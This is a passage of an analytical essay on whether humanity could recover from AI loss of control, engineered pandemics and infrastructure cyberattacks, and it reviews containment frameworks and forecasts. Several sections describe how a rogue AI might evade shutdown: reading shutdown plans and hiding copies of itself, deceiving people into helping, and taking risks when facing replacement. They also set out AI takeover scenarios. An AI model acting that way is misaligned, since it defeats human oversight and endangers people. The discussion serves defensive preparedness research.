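How much harm the Conficker worm did to a computer depended heavily on what the owner had done weeks earlier. A third view of recoverability, which generalises from cases like this, is that the point of no return depends as much on the society as on the disaster. On this view, a society that had prepared could survive a pathogen, cyberattack or escaped agent that would damage an unprepared one beyond repair.

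In the doubling model described earlier, people who noticed the problem after 30 days had about 20 days left before the response broke down. A society with stored equipment, a rehearsed plan and clear legal powers might start removing cases within 5 days, when there are about 325,000. A society that first has to settle who is in charge and order the equipment might need 25 days. By then there would be more than 30 million cases, and the response would already have broken down.

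Preparation can also change how much a society can withstand. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, gives examples for all three hazards. In a pandemic, a country would have to get through the early phase with the defences it already had. A power company that keeps manual controls can go back to them if its AI fails, but if engineers have rebuilt the system so it cannot run without AI, repairs will be extremely difficult. A data centre that can pick out one customer's misbehaving AI can stop it without cutting off everyone else, but current designs make this hard.

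The usual word for this is resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), borrow other scholars' definition of it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), a society's resilience depends on how well its people work through a repeated cycle of adapting to AI.

### Gruetzemacher's framework for loss of control

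Gruetzemacher's framework, which he calls preliminary, applies this idea to AI systems that are already outside human control.

The first step is to separate cases where recovery would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. People have to identify the impossible cases in advance and make them less severe. Gruetzemacher suggests starting by asking experts to list every condition that must hold for people to be able to regain control. One might be that staff can still shut down large power stations by hand.

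Gruetzemacher next separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, much as automated trading has caused sudden stock market crashes. For this he proposes a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that people can reset quickly, like the rule that halts share trading when prices plunge. If the breaker fails, it should disconnect the systems by default. Against an adversary, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. Officials would authorise each one and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

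Gruetzemacher also counts it as an accident if people gradually become so dependent on AI that they lose the skills to manage without it. A circuit breaker seems a poor remedy for that, because a decline over many years may never trip it, and if it did, people might not know how to run things themselves.

The third step is to match the response to the severity of the incident. Gruetzemacher uses three classes, based on how much infrastructure people would have to restrict.

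| Class | Reach of the response | Example against an adversary | Example against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Isolate the AI system | Automatic kill switch |
| 1 | Serious limits on infrastructure | Cut network connections | Regulators order AI systems across many industries to shut down |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Turn off power and factories | Several countries shut systems down together |

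Even a Class 0 incident can do a lot of damage. In one of his examples, an agent spreads malware that exploits many unknown software flaws before the agent's developer switches it off. He would move up a class only when the harm from the incident exceeded roughly what the stronger response would cause. He reserves Class 2 for cases such as the imminent disempowerment of humanity.

The response begins with containment, which means cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. For example, a cloud company could shut down all its data centres in one region. Containment succeeds if the AI can no longer act freely, even if it survives. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on machines that the authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated AI might have spread to people's home devices.

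The next step is to neutralise the threat before anyone relaxes containment. One measure is to restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" and check them before reconnecting them. Gruetzemacher also considers options RAND has studied, such as AI built to hunt down rogue agents. The surest method would be to replace all the network and computing equipment, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the disaster had already come close to ending civilisation.

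People can then concentrate on recovery, which includes repairing the damage from the AI and any damage from the shutdowns. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it left people free to change course, so restoring electricity would not be enough if a small group had taken permanent control in the meantime. One way to prepare is to decide how government will continue if its usual buildings, officials and communications are unavailable.

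Resilience is the part of the framework that could move the point of no return. Gruetzemacher wants to remove the easiest routes to a decisive strategic advantage, so that recovery becomes extremely costly in cases where it would have been impossible. One of his proposals is to build robots that stop working unless people periodically renew a cryptographic authorisation, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot override it. An AI that seized a factory's robots would lose them when the authorisation ran out, unless it could get people to renew it.

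He also wants societies to be able to withstand their own emergency measures, for instance by making food supplies more secure. This would limit the harm from a shutdown and could make leaders more willing to order one in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rogue agent would kill ten million people and a shutdown that was certain to stop it would kill two million. Counting only expected deaths, leaders should order the shutdown if they are more than 20% sure that the threat is real. If food and medicine reserves cut the deaths from a shutdown to 200,000, that threshold falls to 2%. Leaders could then act much earlier, which matters because Gruetzemacher expects that reaching high confidence may take time.

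The framework has two large gaps. Gruetzemacher leaves out how people would detect and verify an incident, and he says little about how countries would coordinate, although he thinks no single country could manage a major incident involving widely distributed AI. His examples also assume that systems secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence. If that is wrong, or if the experts' list omits one workable route to power, a case that people had classed as extremely costly might actually be impossible.

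### Preparing for lesser disasters

The case for resilience does not depend on superintelligence. Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios and considers a future in which damaging AI accidents are common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee every way failures will combine.

Jackson argues that a country could gain a lasting advantage by handling such accidents better than its rivals. In one of his illustrations, the country that comes second in the race to advanced AI has accident costs 5% lower than the winner's. To put invented figures on this, if AI brought each country $100 billion a year in benefits and accidents cost the winner $102 billion, the winner would lose $2 billion a year. The runner-up's accidents would cost $96.9 billion, so it would gain $3.1 billion.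 Even governments that care mainly about competing would therefore have a reason to prepare.

Many of Jackson's measures are meant to stop a small failure from spreading. For example, a company could limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't fill a supplier's system with thousands of orders. But Jackson also describes a weakest-link problem, in which a company may decide not to pay for protection if it expects a careless supplier to pass the damage on anyway. Preparation by one company or town may therefore achieve little unless others prepare too.

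Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would limit how much restricting access could achieve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that restrictions are brittle, because if safety depends on keeping a model in a few hands, one theft or leak can defeat it. Controls on dangerous biological materials would still be useful whichever model an attacker had.

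These authors disagree about superintelligence. Gruetzemacher wants defences that would work against one. Jackson doesn't rule one out, and suggests that preparing for moderate disasters might also help in extreme ones. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but reject the idea that a superintelligence would overcome the organisational, legal and social limits on what AI can change. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they considered.

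The disagreement affects what counts as preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some measures they think would help in any future, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They also cautiously favour releasing models openly, because competition and wide access would give more defenders good tools and make society less dependent on any one model. They admit that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control, and the forum post on replicating agents opposes it.

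### Objections to relying on preparation

Unlike a virus, a capable adversary could plan attacks on the preparations themselves. A state or an AI might sabotage a vaccine warehouse. An AI might also read the shutdown plans and hide copies of itself in places the plans do not cover.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. However clever an AI is, it cannot use a network to operate a switch that is not connected to one. It would have to persuade or deceive someone into helping, and the attempt might fail or give it away. If it needed two people to cooperate and had an independent one-in-five chance of persuading each, it would succeed one time in 25. But if it could keep trying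 unnoticed, it would have about an even chance of succeeding within 17 attempts, so the safeguard depends on people noticing the failures and responding to them.

Gruetzemacher adds that good preparations might deter an AI from trying to take over, by making its plans less certain to work. But he notes that an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might take significant risks. Deterrence would therefore be weakest against an AI that had little to lose by trying.

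*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) describes a disagreement over how long safeguards of this sort will work. The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI progress accelerating rapidly, expects controls other than alignment to help with weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay, are more hopeful about such controls. Both sides agree that alignment should not be the only line of defence.

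Another objection is that defences may come too late. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will do things that people now assume AI cannot do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that governments lacked even a common framework for analysing and responding to such incidents.

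Societies may even be losing some of the resilience they already have. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than people can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect people to have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course as AI replaces workers. They think there is still time to make changes, but that doing so will become much harder and more expensive once AI is built into these systems.

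Defenders can use AI too, and the joint essay agrees that this may improve responses to cyberattacks and other threats. Some protections also don't have to keep pace with AI. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers could be installed now without much political difficulty, and a food reserve stays useful as AI models improve. These replies are more convincing for blackouts and weak rogue agents than for an AI that improves drastically within months, because governments cannot rebuild power stations and supply chains that quickly.

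Finally, confidence in recovery may encourage people to take more risks. De Backer (2026), in *Resilience without limits*, an essay about crises in general, complains that those who talk about resilience promise people they can absorb shocks and carry on, without saying what they will lose. The worry has some basis in AI, since Jackson himself lists support for "national racing" towards more advanced AI as a benefit of resilience.

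More risk-taking could cancel out the gains from preparation. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and, if one happens, a 20% chance that people cannot recover. The overall chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is then 2%. If preparation cuts the 20% to 10%, the overall chance falls to 1%. But if governments feel safer as a result and accept a 25% chance of catastrophe, the overall chance rises to 2.5%, and survivable catastrophes also become more common.

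Jackson replies that prevention is necessary but not sufficient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also combine prevention with preparation in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make AI systems more resilient while giving priority to avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes. Realistic exercises can help prevent overconfidence, and Jackson recommends that emergency planners include AI incidents in theirs. For example, a water company that tries to run its pumps by hand for a day will find out whether its staff still know how.

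## Would enough people and institutions survive an engineered pandemic?

An engineered pathogen would kill people but leave power stations, libraries and seed stores standing. A water company can rehearse running its pumps by hand, but that wouldn't help if a bad enough pandemic killed its staff. Recovery would depend on how many people survived, where they were, and whether they could still run institutions together.

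A pandemic could be terrible and still leave civilisation working. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a 2025 exercise in which senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with the help of AI. In the scenario, the pandemic killed 60 million people, less than 1% of the world's population.

If many more people died, civilisation might collapse. Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once, including industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government, for more than six months. If people later rebuilt these systems, even after several centuries, the pandemic would have been a survivable disaster. The forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* describes a collapse after which population,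 science, technology and industry never return to their earlier levels. This would leave about as little chance of correction as extinction would, even though some people would still be alive.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes how he and two colleagues tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

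The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Making extremely powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could in principle leave Earth uninhabitable, though the team was unsure what AI would add. It was least certain about pathogens. Vermeer thinks that a single pathogen would leave enough people to revive the species, but that a combination could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so something would still have to infect them or kill them in another way. According to the extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't determine whether extinction from pathogens was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility".

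An AI would need four things to cause human extinction by any route: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without them. The last would be difficult because the power stations and data centres an AI depends on would almost certainly shut down as their staff died. RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible unless an actor deliberately sought it, and that such an actor would still have to overcome major constraints.

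Human attackers would face a similar problem, since they would have to survive their own pandemic and then hunt down any other survivors. Few people would want to kill everyone else, but the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve agent attacks in Japan in the 1990s, hoped to leave only several thousand of its own members alive, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the academic research, *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Attackers with smaller ambitions could still cause a collapse by misjudging what they had released, a possibility RAND's conclusion doesn't cover.

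The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, replied the next month in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction as slowly as it liked. The Observatory also thought RAND was wrong to assume that an AI would need capable robots, since it could hire or persuade people instead.

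One reader answered that RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone, and that critics ought to name a strategy it had missed, but agreed that RAND probably overestimated how much better robots would have to become. The Rotterdam example is a good reason not to use the study to dismiss loss of control. It is less relevant to a pathogen that people release with an AI's help, because the pathogen doesn't give anyone control over the survivors. For that case, RAND was right to start with how many people would be left.

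### Counting the survivors

If a pathogen infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, about 800,000 would survive. More generally, if a pathogen infects a share *a* of the population and kills a share *f* of those it infects, the number of survivors is

8 billion × (1 − *a* × *f*)

| Share of people infected | Share of infected people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.99% | 800,000 |
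| 99% | 99.99% | about 81 million |
| 90% | 99.99% | about 801 million |
| 100% | 90% | 800 million |
| 50% | 50% | 6 billion |

If a disease kills 99.99% of the people it infects, about a hundred times as many people survive when it misses one person in a hundred as when it infects everyone. At such high death rates, nearly all the survivors are people who never caught it, so isolation matters much more than whether the disease kills 99.9% or 99.99% of those infected.

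Several pathogens at once would kill a larger share of the people exposed to them. If everyone caught two diseases, each of which independently killed 99% of people, one person in 10,000 would survive both, which again leaves 800,000. A third such disease would leave 8,000. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because someone healthy enough to survive one disease might be more likely to survive the next. The calculation also excludes people who are never exposed. If 1% of people stayed completely isolated, 80 million would live however many pathogens were circulating.

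People would need enough food to stay isolated until the danger had passed. New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods by closing its borders, but it still imported fuel and medicine from countries that were functioning. The places that could last longest without trade, such as remote islands and villages that grow their own food, have few vaccine laboratories or power engineers. A pandemic could therefore leave tens of millions of people alive but kill most of those who know how to run a modern economy.

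Disease rarely kills off a whole species, which is somewhat reassuring. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic that would cause human extinction on its own. This is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because an engineered pathogen might not have the limits of a natural one.

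### How small a population could continue

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A population can sometimes recover from the lower part of that range. The roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of some inherited diseases. Vermeer more cautiously says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

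Accidents, hunger and bad weather would threaten a small population before genetics did. Rodriguez thinks extinction within about a generation would be exceedingly unlikely if half of all people died and infrastructure survived. She thinks it would be very unlikely after 90% deaths and fairly unlikely after 99.99%, even with damaged infrastructure and a changed climate in both cases. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

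She argues in part that scattered groups would be unlikely to all die out. Suppose 800,000 survivors lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance of every group dying out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 10,000, it would be about 45%. But a 99% chance of dying out is much harder to believe for a group of 10,000, since nearly all such groups would have to be unable to feed themselves.

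Independence is a fair assumption for many dangers, since a drought in one region doesn't affect a group on another continent. It's a worse assumption for disease, because a pathogen that was still circulating could reach one group after another. Fear of infection might also keep survivors away from strangers for years. Rodriguez lists this fear among her main uncertainties, because groups that never met could each stay below the minimum viable population.

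The survivors would have time to learn to grow food, because shops, warehouses and pharmacies would still hold food and medicine. The fewer people survived, the longer these stocks would last. She estimates that they would support billions of people for only several months to a year, but might support a much smaller population for a decade. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. If the pandemic killed them at the same rate as everyone else, 800,000 survivors would include 100,000 to 200,000 people who knew how to grow food by hand.

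The best evidence against Rodriguez's optimism comes from explorers. The more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic in the 1840s, were fit and well supplied, but they lacked the local knowledge that the Inuit living there had built up over centuries, and they all died. Rodriguez checked a bestselling survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved several such expeditions and found nearly all of it. But her estimates of how many people could learn these skills in time are guesses, as she acknowledges, and some rest on a few hours of reading.

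### Evidence from past depopulations

The Black Death killed a quarter to a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and about a tenth of the world's population. According to A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the philosopher William MacAskill's chapter on collapse, Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the deaths did little to hold back its economic and technological development. European governments, courts and universities mostly kept operating.

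Disease and conquest did far more lasting damage in the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population after Europeans arrived. Millions of the survivors' descendants are alive today, but the Aztec and Inca states are gone. The comparison is imperfect, because the invaders took advantage of the epidemics and nobody would invade from outside after a global pandemic. But it does show that a people can survive a catastrophe that destroys their institutions.

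Hiroshima is often cited as an example of fast recovery. The 1945 atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people, yet limited train service resumed within days, and the population returned to its earlier level within a decade. But the rest of Japan could send help, and later other countries could too. After a global pandemic, help would have to come from whichever regions had escaped the worst.

No past event has killed more than about a fifth of humanity, so nobody has seen how a modern economy copes with losses on that scale. Medieval Europeans mostly ate food from nearby fields, but a modern city depends on fuel, spare parts and chemicals from many countries, and on small numbers of specialists who are hard to replace. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists in resilience expect the world economy to collapse if 40% of people die or stop working, though she could find no written source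 for the figure. Fear could therefore cause a collapse at a lower death toll, because the people who run the power grid might stay home to avoid infection. Rodriguez thinks it more likely that 4 billion survivors would keep essential systems going in at least some places.

If even one large industrial region kept working, its people could study the pathogen, make vaccines and help other regions rebuild, much as the rest of Japan helped Hiroshima.

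### Whether survivors would rebuild

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people could probably re-establish civilisation even if no region kept working, because people have founded civilisations independently at least seven times. Survivors would start with advantages the first founders lacked, such as domesticated crops and animals, and metal they could reuse without smelting ore.

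Industry is a harder case because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention. In a draft on rebuilding, Rodriguez's best guess is that industrialisation would take 10,000 years to arise if history ran again from the start of farming. She argues that survivors would be much faster because they would have books, tools and machines to copy. Her optimistic range for regaining today's technology is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

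She converts these times into odds using an estimate that natural events such as asteroid impacts give humanity at most a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction each year. Over 100 years that upper limit comes to about 0.01%, and over 33,000 years to a little under 4%. This is roughly how she reaches a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery.

These odds are probably too high. The calculation assumes that survivors would eventually succeed unless a natural disaster wiped them out first, but they might instead remain simple farmers permanently. It also takes its annual extinction risk from the long record of the genus *Homo*, while the survivors might be a few scattered groups in a damaged world. If their annual risk were 1 in 10,000, an invented figure, they would have about a 10% chance of dying out over 1,000 years and a 63% chance over 10,000. RAND similarly said that a much smaller population would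 be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are likely to be substantially wrong. She now gives somewhat more weight to permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

Survivors might also lack the fuel to rebuild industry, because early industry ran on coal near the surface and much of it is gone. A Happier World expects humanity to recover even after losing 99% of its population, but says the remaining 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise if coal were hard to reach.

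*Population After a Catastrophe* is more pessimistic. It examines three models of population growth and finds full recovery after a major global catastrophe unlikely. The growth rate matters a great deal. At 1% a year, 800,000 people would become 8 billion in a little over 900 years, but at 0.1% they would need more than 9,000. The *Irrecoverable collapse* post adds that technological progress depends on population, since fewer people make fewer discoveries. One reader replied to *Population After a Catastrophe* that even if 90% of people died, only some places might return to preindustrial life. Survivors also wouldn't need to number 8 billion to correct their mistakes. The world had about 1 billion people in 1800, when smallpox vaccination had just begun.

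Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks a collapse is unlikely to be permanent or lead to extinction, though he can't rule out either. In a comment on the video from A Happier World, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's. For example, a society could rebuild its power stations and produce vaccines again but not allow free speech.

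### What stops a pandemic

How close a pandemic gets to these numbers depends on how soon people can stop it spreading. In the early stages, an epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average and shrinks if each infects fewer than one. Suppose each patient would normally infect three people, and that masks and cleaner air would each halve transmission. With only one of these measures, each patient would still infect 1.5 people and the outbreak would grow. With both, each would infect 0.75 people, and the outbreak would shrink without a vaccine or a cure.

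**Detection** has to come first. Doctors in Wuhan reported an unusual cluster of pneumonia at the end of December 2019, a few weeks after the first known patients fell ill. Routinely testing sewage and travellers could shorten that delay, especially if laboratories looked for unfamiliar genetic material as well as known diseases. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants judged better surveillance and early warning the most important capability to develop.

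Protective equipment works as soon as people put it on, even if nobody has identified the pathogen. Reusable respirators, which are tight-fitting masks with replaceable filters, can last for months. But factories can take months to increase production, as shortages of much simpler masks showed in 2020, so countries have to stockpile equipment before a pandemic starts. A country of 60 million would need six million respirators to equip the one person in ten who keeps food, water, power and hospitals going.

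**Clean air** also works against airborne diseases that nobody has identified. A portable filter starts to help within minutes, but improving the ventilation in a country's schools, offices and hospitals takes years. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) covers such physical measures for attacks severe enough that medicine might come too late.

Vaccines take longest. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a trial vaccine about nine weeks later. Britain authorised a vaccine that December, less than eleven months after the genome appeared, which beat the previous record by several years. About half the world's people had received a full course by the end of 2021. Governments and vaccine developers now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days, but they may not find one that works.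 Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for about forty years without success.

Even 100 days might be too long to wait for a vaccine. With the three-day doubling time in the earlier growth model, 100 cases would grow to the size of the world's population in about 80 days. Real epidemics would not grow that steadily, but most of the harm would still come before the first doses. If people could stretch the doubling time to 30 days, the same growth would take more than two years. Protective equipment and clean air would thus give scientists time to make a vaccine, and keep enough workers alive and willing to work in the meantime.

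ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from other researchers in which these defences fail. In the "wildfire" scenario, illness disrupts food, water, power and policing until society breaks down. In the "stealth" scenario, most people catch a disease before anyone realises it is dangerous. Respirators and reserves would help most in the wildfire scenario. The stealth scenario would require routine surveillance and air that was clean before anyone raised the alarm.

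### Mirror bacteria

Most pandemics end, or at least become less deadly, as people develop immunity. A pandemic of mirror bacteria might be an exception. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same forms in its proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a synthetic organism built from the opposite forms.

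In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the group concluded these bacteria would probably resist the organisms that normally prey on bacteria and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They could cause lethal infections in many species, a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

Such an organism would undermine several of the reasons for expecting survivors to recover. Waiting in isolation might not help, because the bacteria could keep growing in soil and water without people to infect. If the same organism reached every continent, survivors in different places would no longer face independent risks. They might also lose crops and livestock. Doctors might find drugs that protected some patients, but nobody could treat all the world's farmland and forests.

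Biologists don't know how well mirror bacteria would grow outside a laboratory or how many species they could infect, and they can't safely find out by releasing some. A release could therefore be a critical try even if it didn't kill everyone quickly. The group thought in 2024 that anyone would need at least a decade to make mirror bacteria. AI has sped up much research since then, so that estimate may be too long. People can still avoid the problem entirely by not making the organism, and they could lift a halt later if the fears proved wrong.

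### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. They included 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of short-term prediction, and 14 specialists in biological risk. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports each group's median estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens by 2100. The tournament counted a fall in the world population to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.

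| Outcome of an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kills at least 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction as a share of the catastrophes that kill at least 10% | about 1 in 80 | about 1 in 3 |

The last row is a rough measure of how recoverable forecasters expect such a catastrophe to be. A pathogen that left fewer than 5,000 people would almost certainly have killed at least a tenth of humanity, so dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. The superforecasters' figures imply that humanity would survive 79 out of 80 such catastrophes, and the experts' figures imply two out of three.

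The measure has several weaknesses. A ratio of two medians may not match what any one forecaster believes. The result also depends on the threshold. Starting from pathogens that kill more than 1% of people gives about 1 in 400 for the superforecasters and 1 in 10 for the experts. The measure also counts a permanent collapse with 6,000 survivors as a success, so it probably makes catastrophes look more recoverable than they are. Only seven of the experts answered the final survey, and Williams says they may not represent their field, partly because the organisers had looked for some people interested in existential risk.

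The same groups thought natural pandemics far more recoverable than engineered ones. Both put the chance of a natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity at roughly 1%, but the superforecasters' estimates imply that only about 1 in 560 of those catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' estimates imply about 1 in 85. Both groups evidently thought engineering would change how bad the worst cases could get.

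Forecasts on Metaculus give another way to estimate the ratio. In its *Ragnarök Question Series*, 166 people gave a 7% chance that a global biological catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, leaving at most about 400 million people. A forecast alongside Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) gives a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 100 million. Multiplying the two gives about 1.5%, close to the superforecasters' 1 in 80 (1.25%).

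This method also gives an estimate of failed recovery. The 31 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* gave a 60.6% chance that it would, if humanity avoided extinction in the first 20 years. Together, the three forecasts imply that about 3.7% of global biological catastrophes would end in extinction or with a population still below 5 billion in the year 3000. The figure for permanent collapse should be lower, because a civilisation of 2 billion could be thriving. The result only indicates the rough size of the risk, because the questions had different forecasters and two of the questions cover disasters of every kind.

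Ord gives a much higher estimate, a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the coming century, which includes permanent collapse. *Exaggerating the risks part 13* argues that he gives too little support for this number, and other researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites call extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely. The tournament's results don't yet show who is right. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to events that have never happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

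Newer forecasts deal with smaller epidemics and give AI a larger role. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that models from 2024 could already help motivated people develop biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% once AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. They thought that safeguards on AI models, along with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could reverse most of the increase in risk. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk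 of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals and finds a similar increase in yearly risk, from 0.15% to 1%, if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills.

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be recoverable by any standard, but these forecasts don't estimate how many of the resulting epidemics would be far worse. If AI made epidemics of every size five times as likely, unrecoverable ones would also be five times as likely, even though the ratio stayed at 1 in 80. If AI also helped experts develop more dangerous pathogens, as OpenAI's Critical threshold describes, a larger share of epidemics would be unrecoverable.

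## How long could attacks on infrastructure keep a society down?

A cyberattack on infrastructure would leave nearly everyone alive on the first day, including the engineers who could repair the damage. Most deaths would come later, if the repairs took too long.

### Why engineers can usually undo the damage

After most cyberattacks the machines still work, and only their software or data needs replacing. Staff can wipe the computers and restore them from backups, or buy new ones. In the meantime they can often run pumps and switches by hand. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and manually restored everyone's power within six hours (Johansmeyer, *Lights Out*, 2025).

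Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, uses "reversibility" to mean how easily and quickly people can undo the damage from an attack. His *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (2023) compared a missile strike on a Ukrainian wind farm with the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest oil pipeline in the United States. The pipeline was down for five days. Several Ukrainian wind farms had already been physically damaged for months when the World Economic Forum's *There's one key advantage when it comes to cyber attacks* (2023) made the same comparison.

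Cyberattacks rarely destroy equipment, but when they do, reinstalling software doesn't help. Stuxnet, a program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010.

Losing the backups can be nearly as bad. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread to Maersk, which carried almost a fifth of the world's shipping. Maersk kept about 150 copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, but they were all connected to one another, and NotPetya wiped all but one, in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. Staff flew that copy to Britain and used it to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, though full recovery took about two months. Without the power cut, they might have had to reconstruct the directory from scratch.

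Damage to one system can also delay repairs to another. Power engineers need telephones, telephone masts need electricity, and the emergency generators for both need fuel from pumps that run on electricity. Independent equipment or fuel, such as a satellite phone or a full tank of diesel, breaks this circle, but breaking it is harder if everyone has the same problem at once. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment warn that many industries now rely on the same few technology products, so one failure could disable organisations that would otherwise help each other.

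### How long past outages lasted

In the cases below, restoring power after a cyberattack took less time than restoring it after bad weather.

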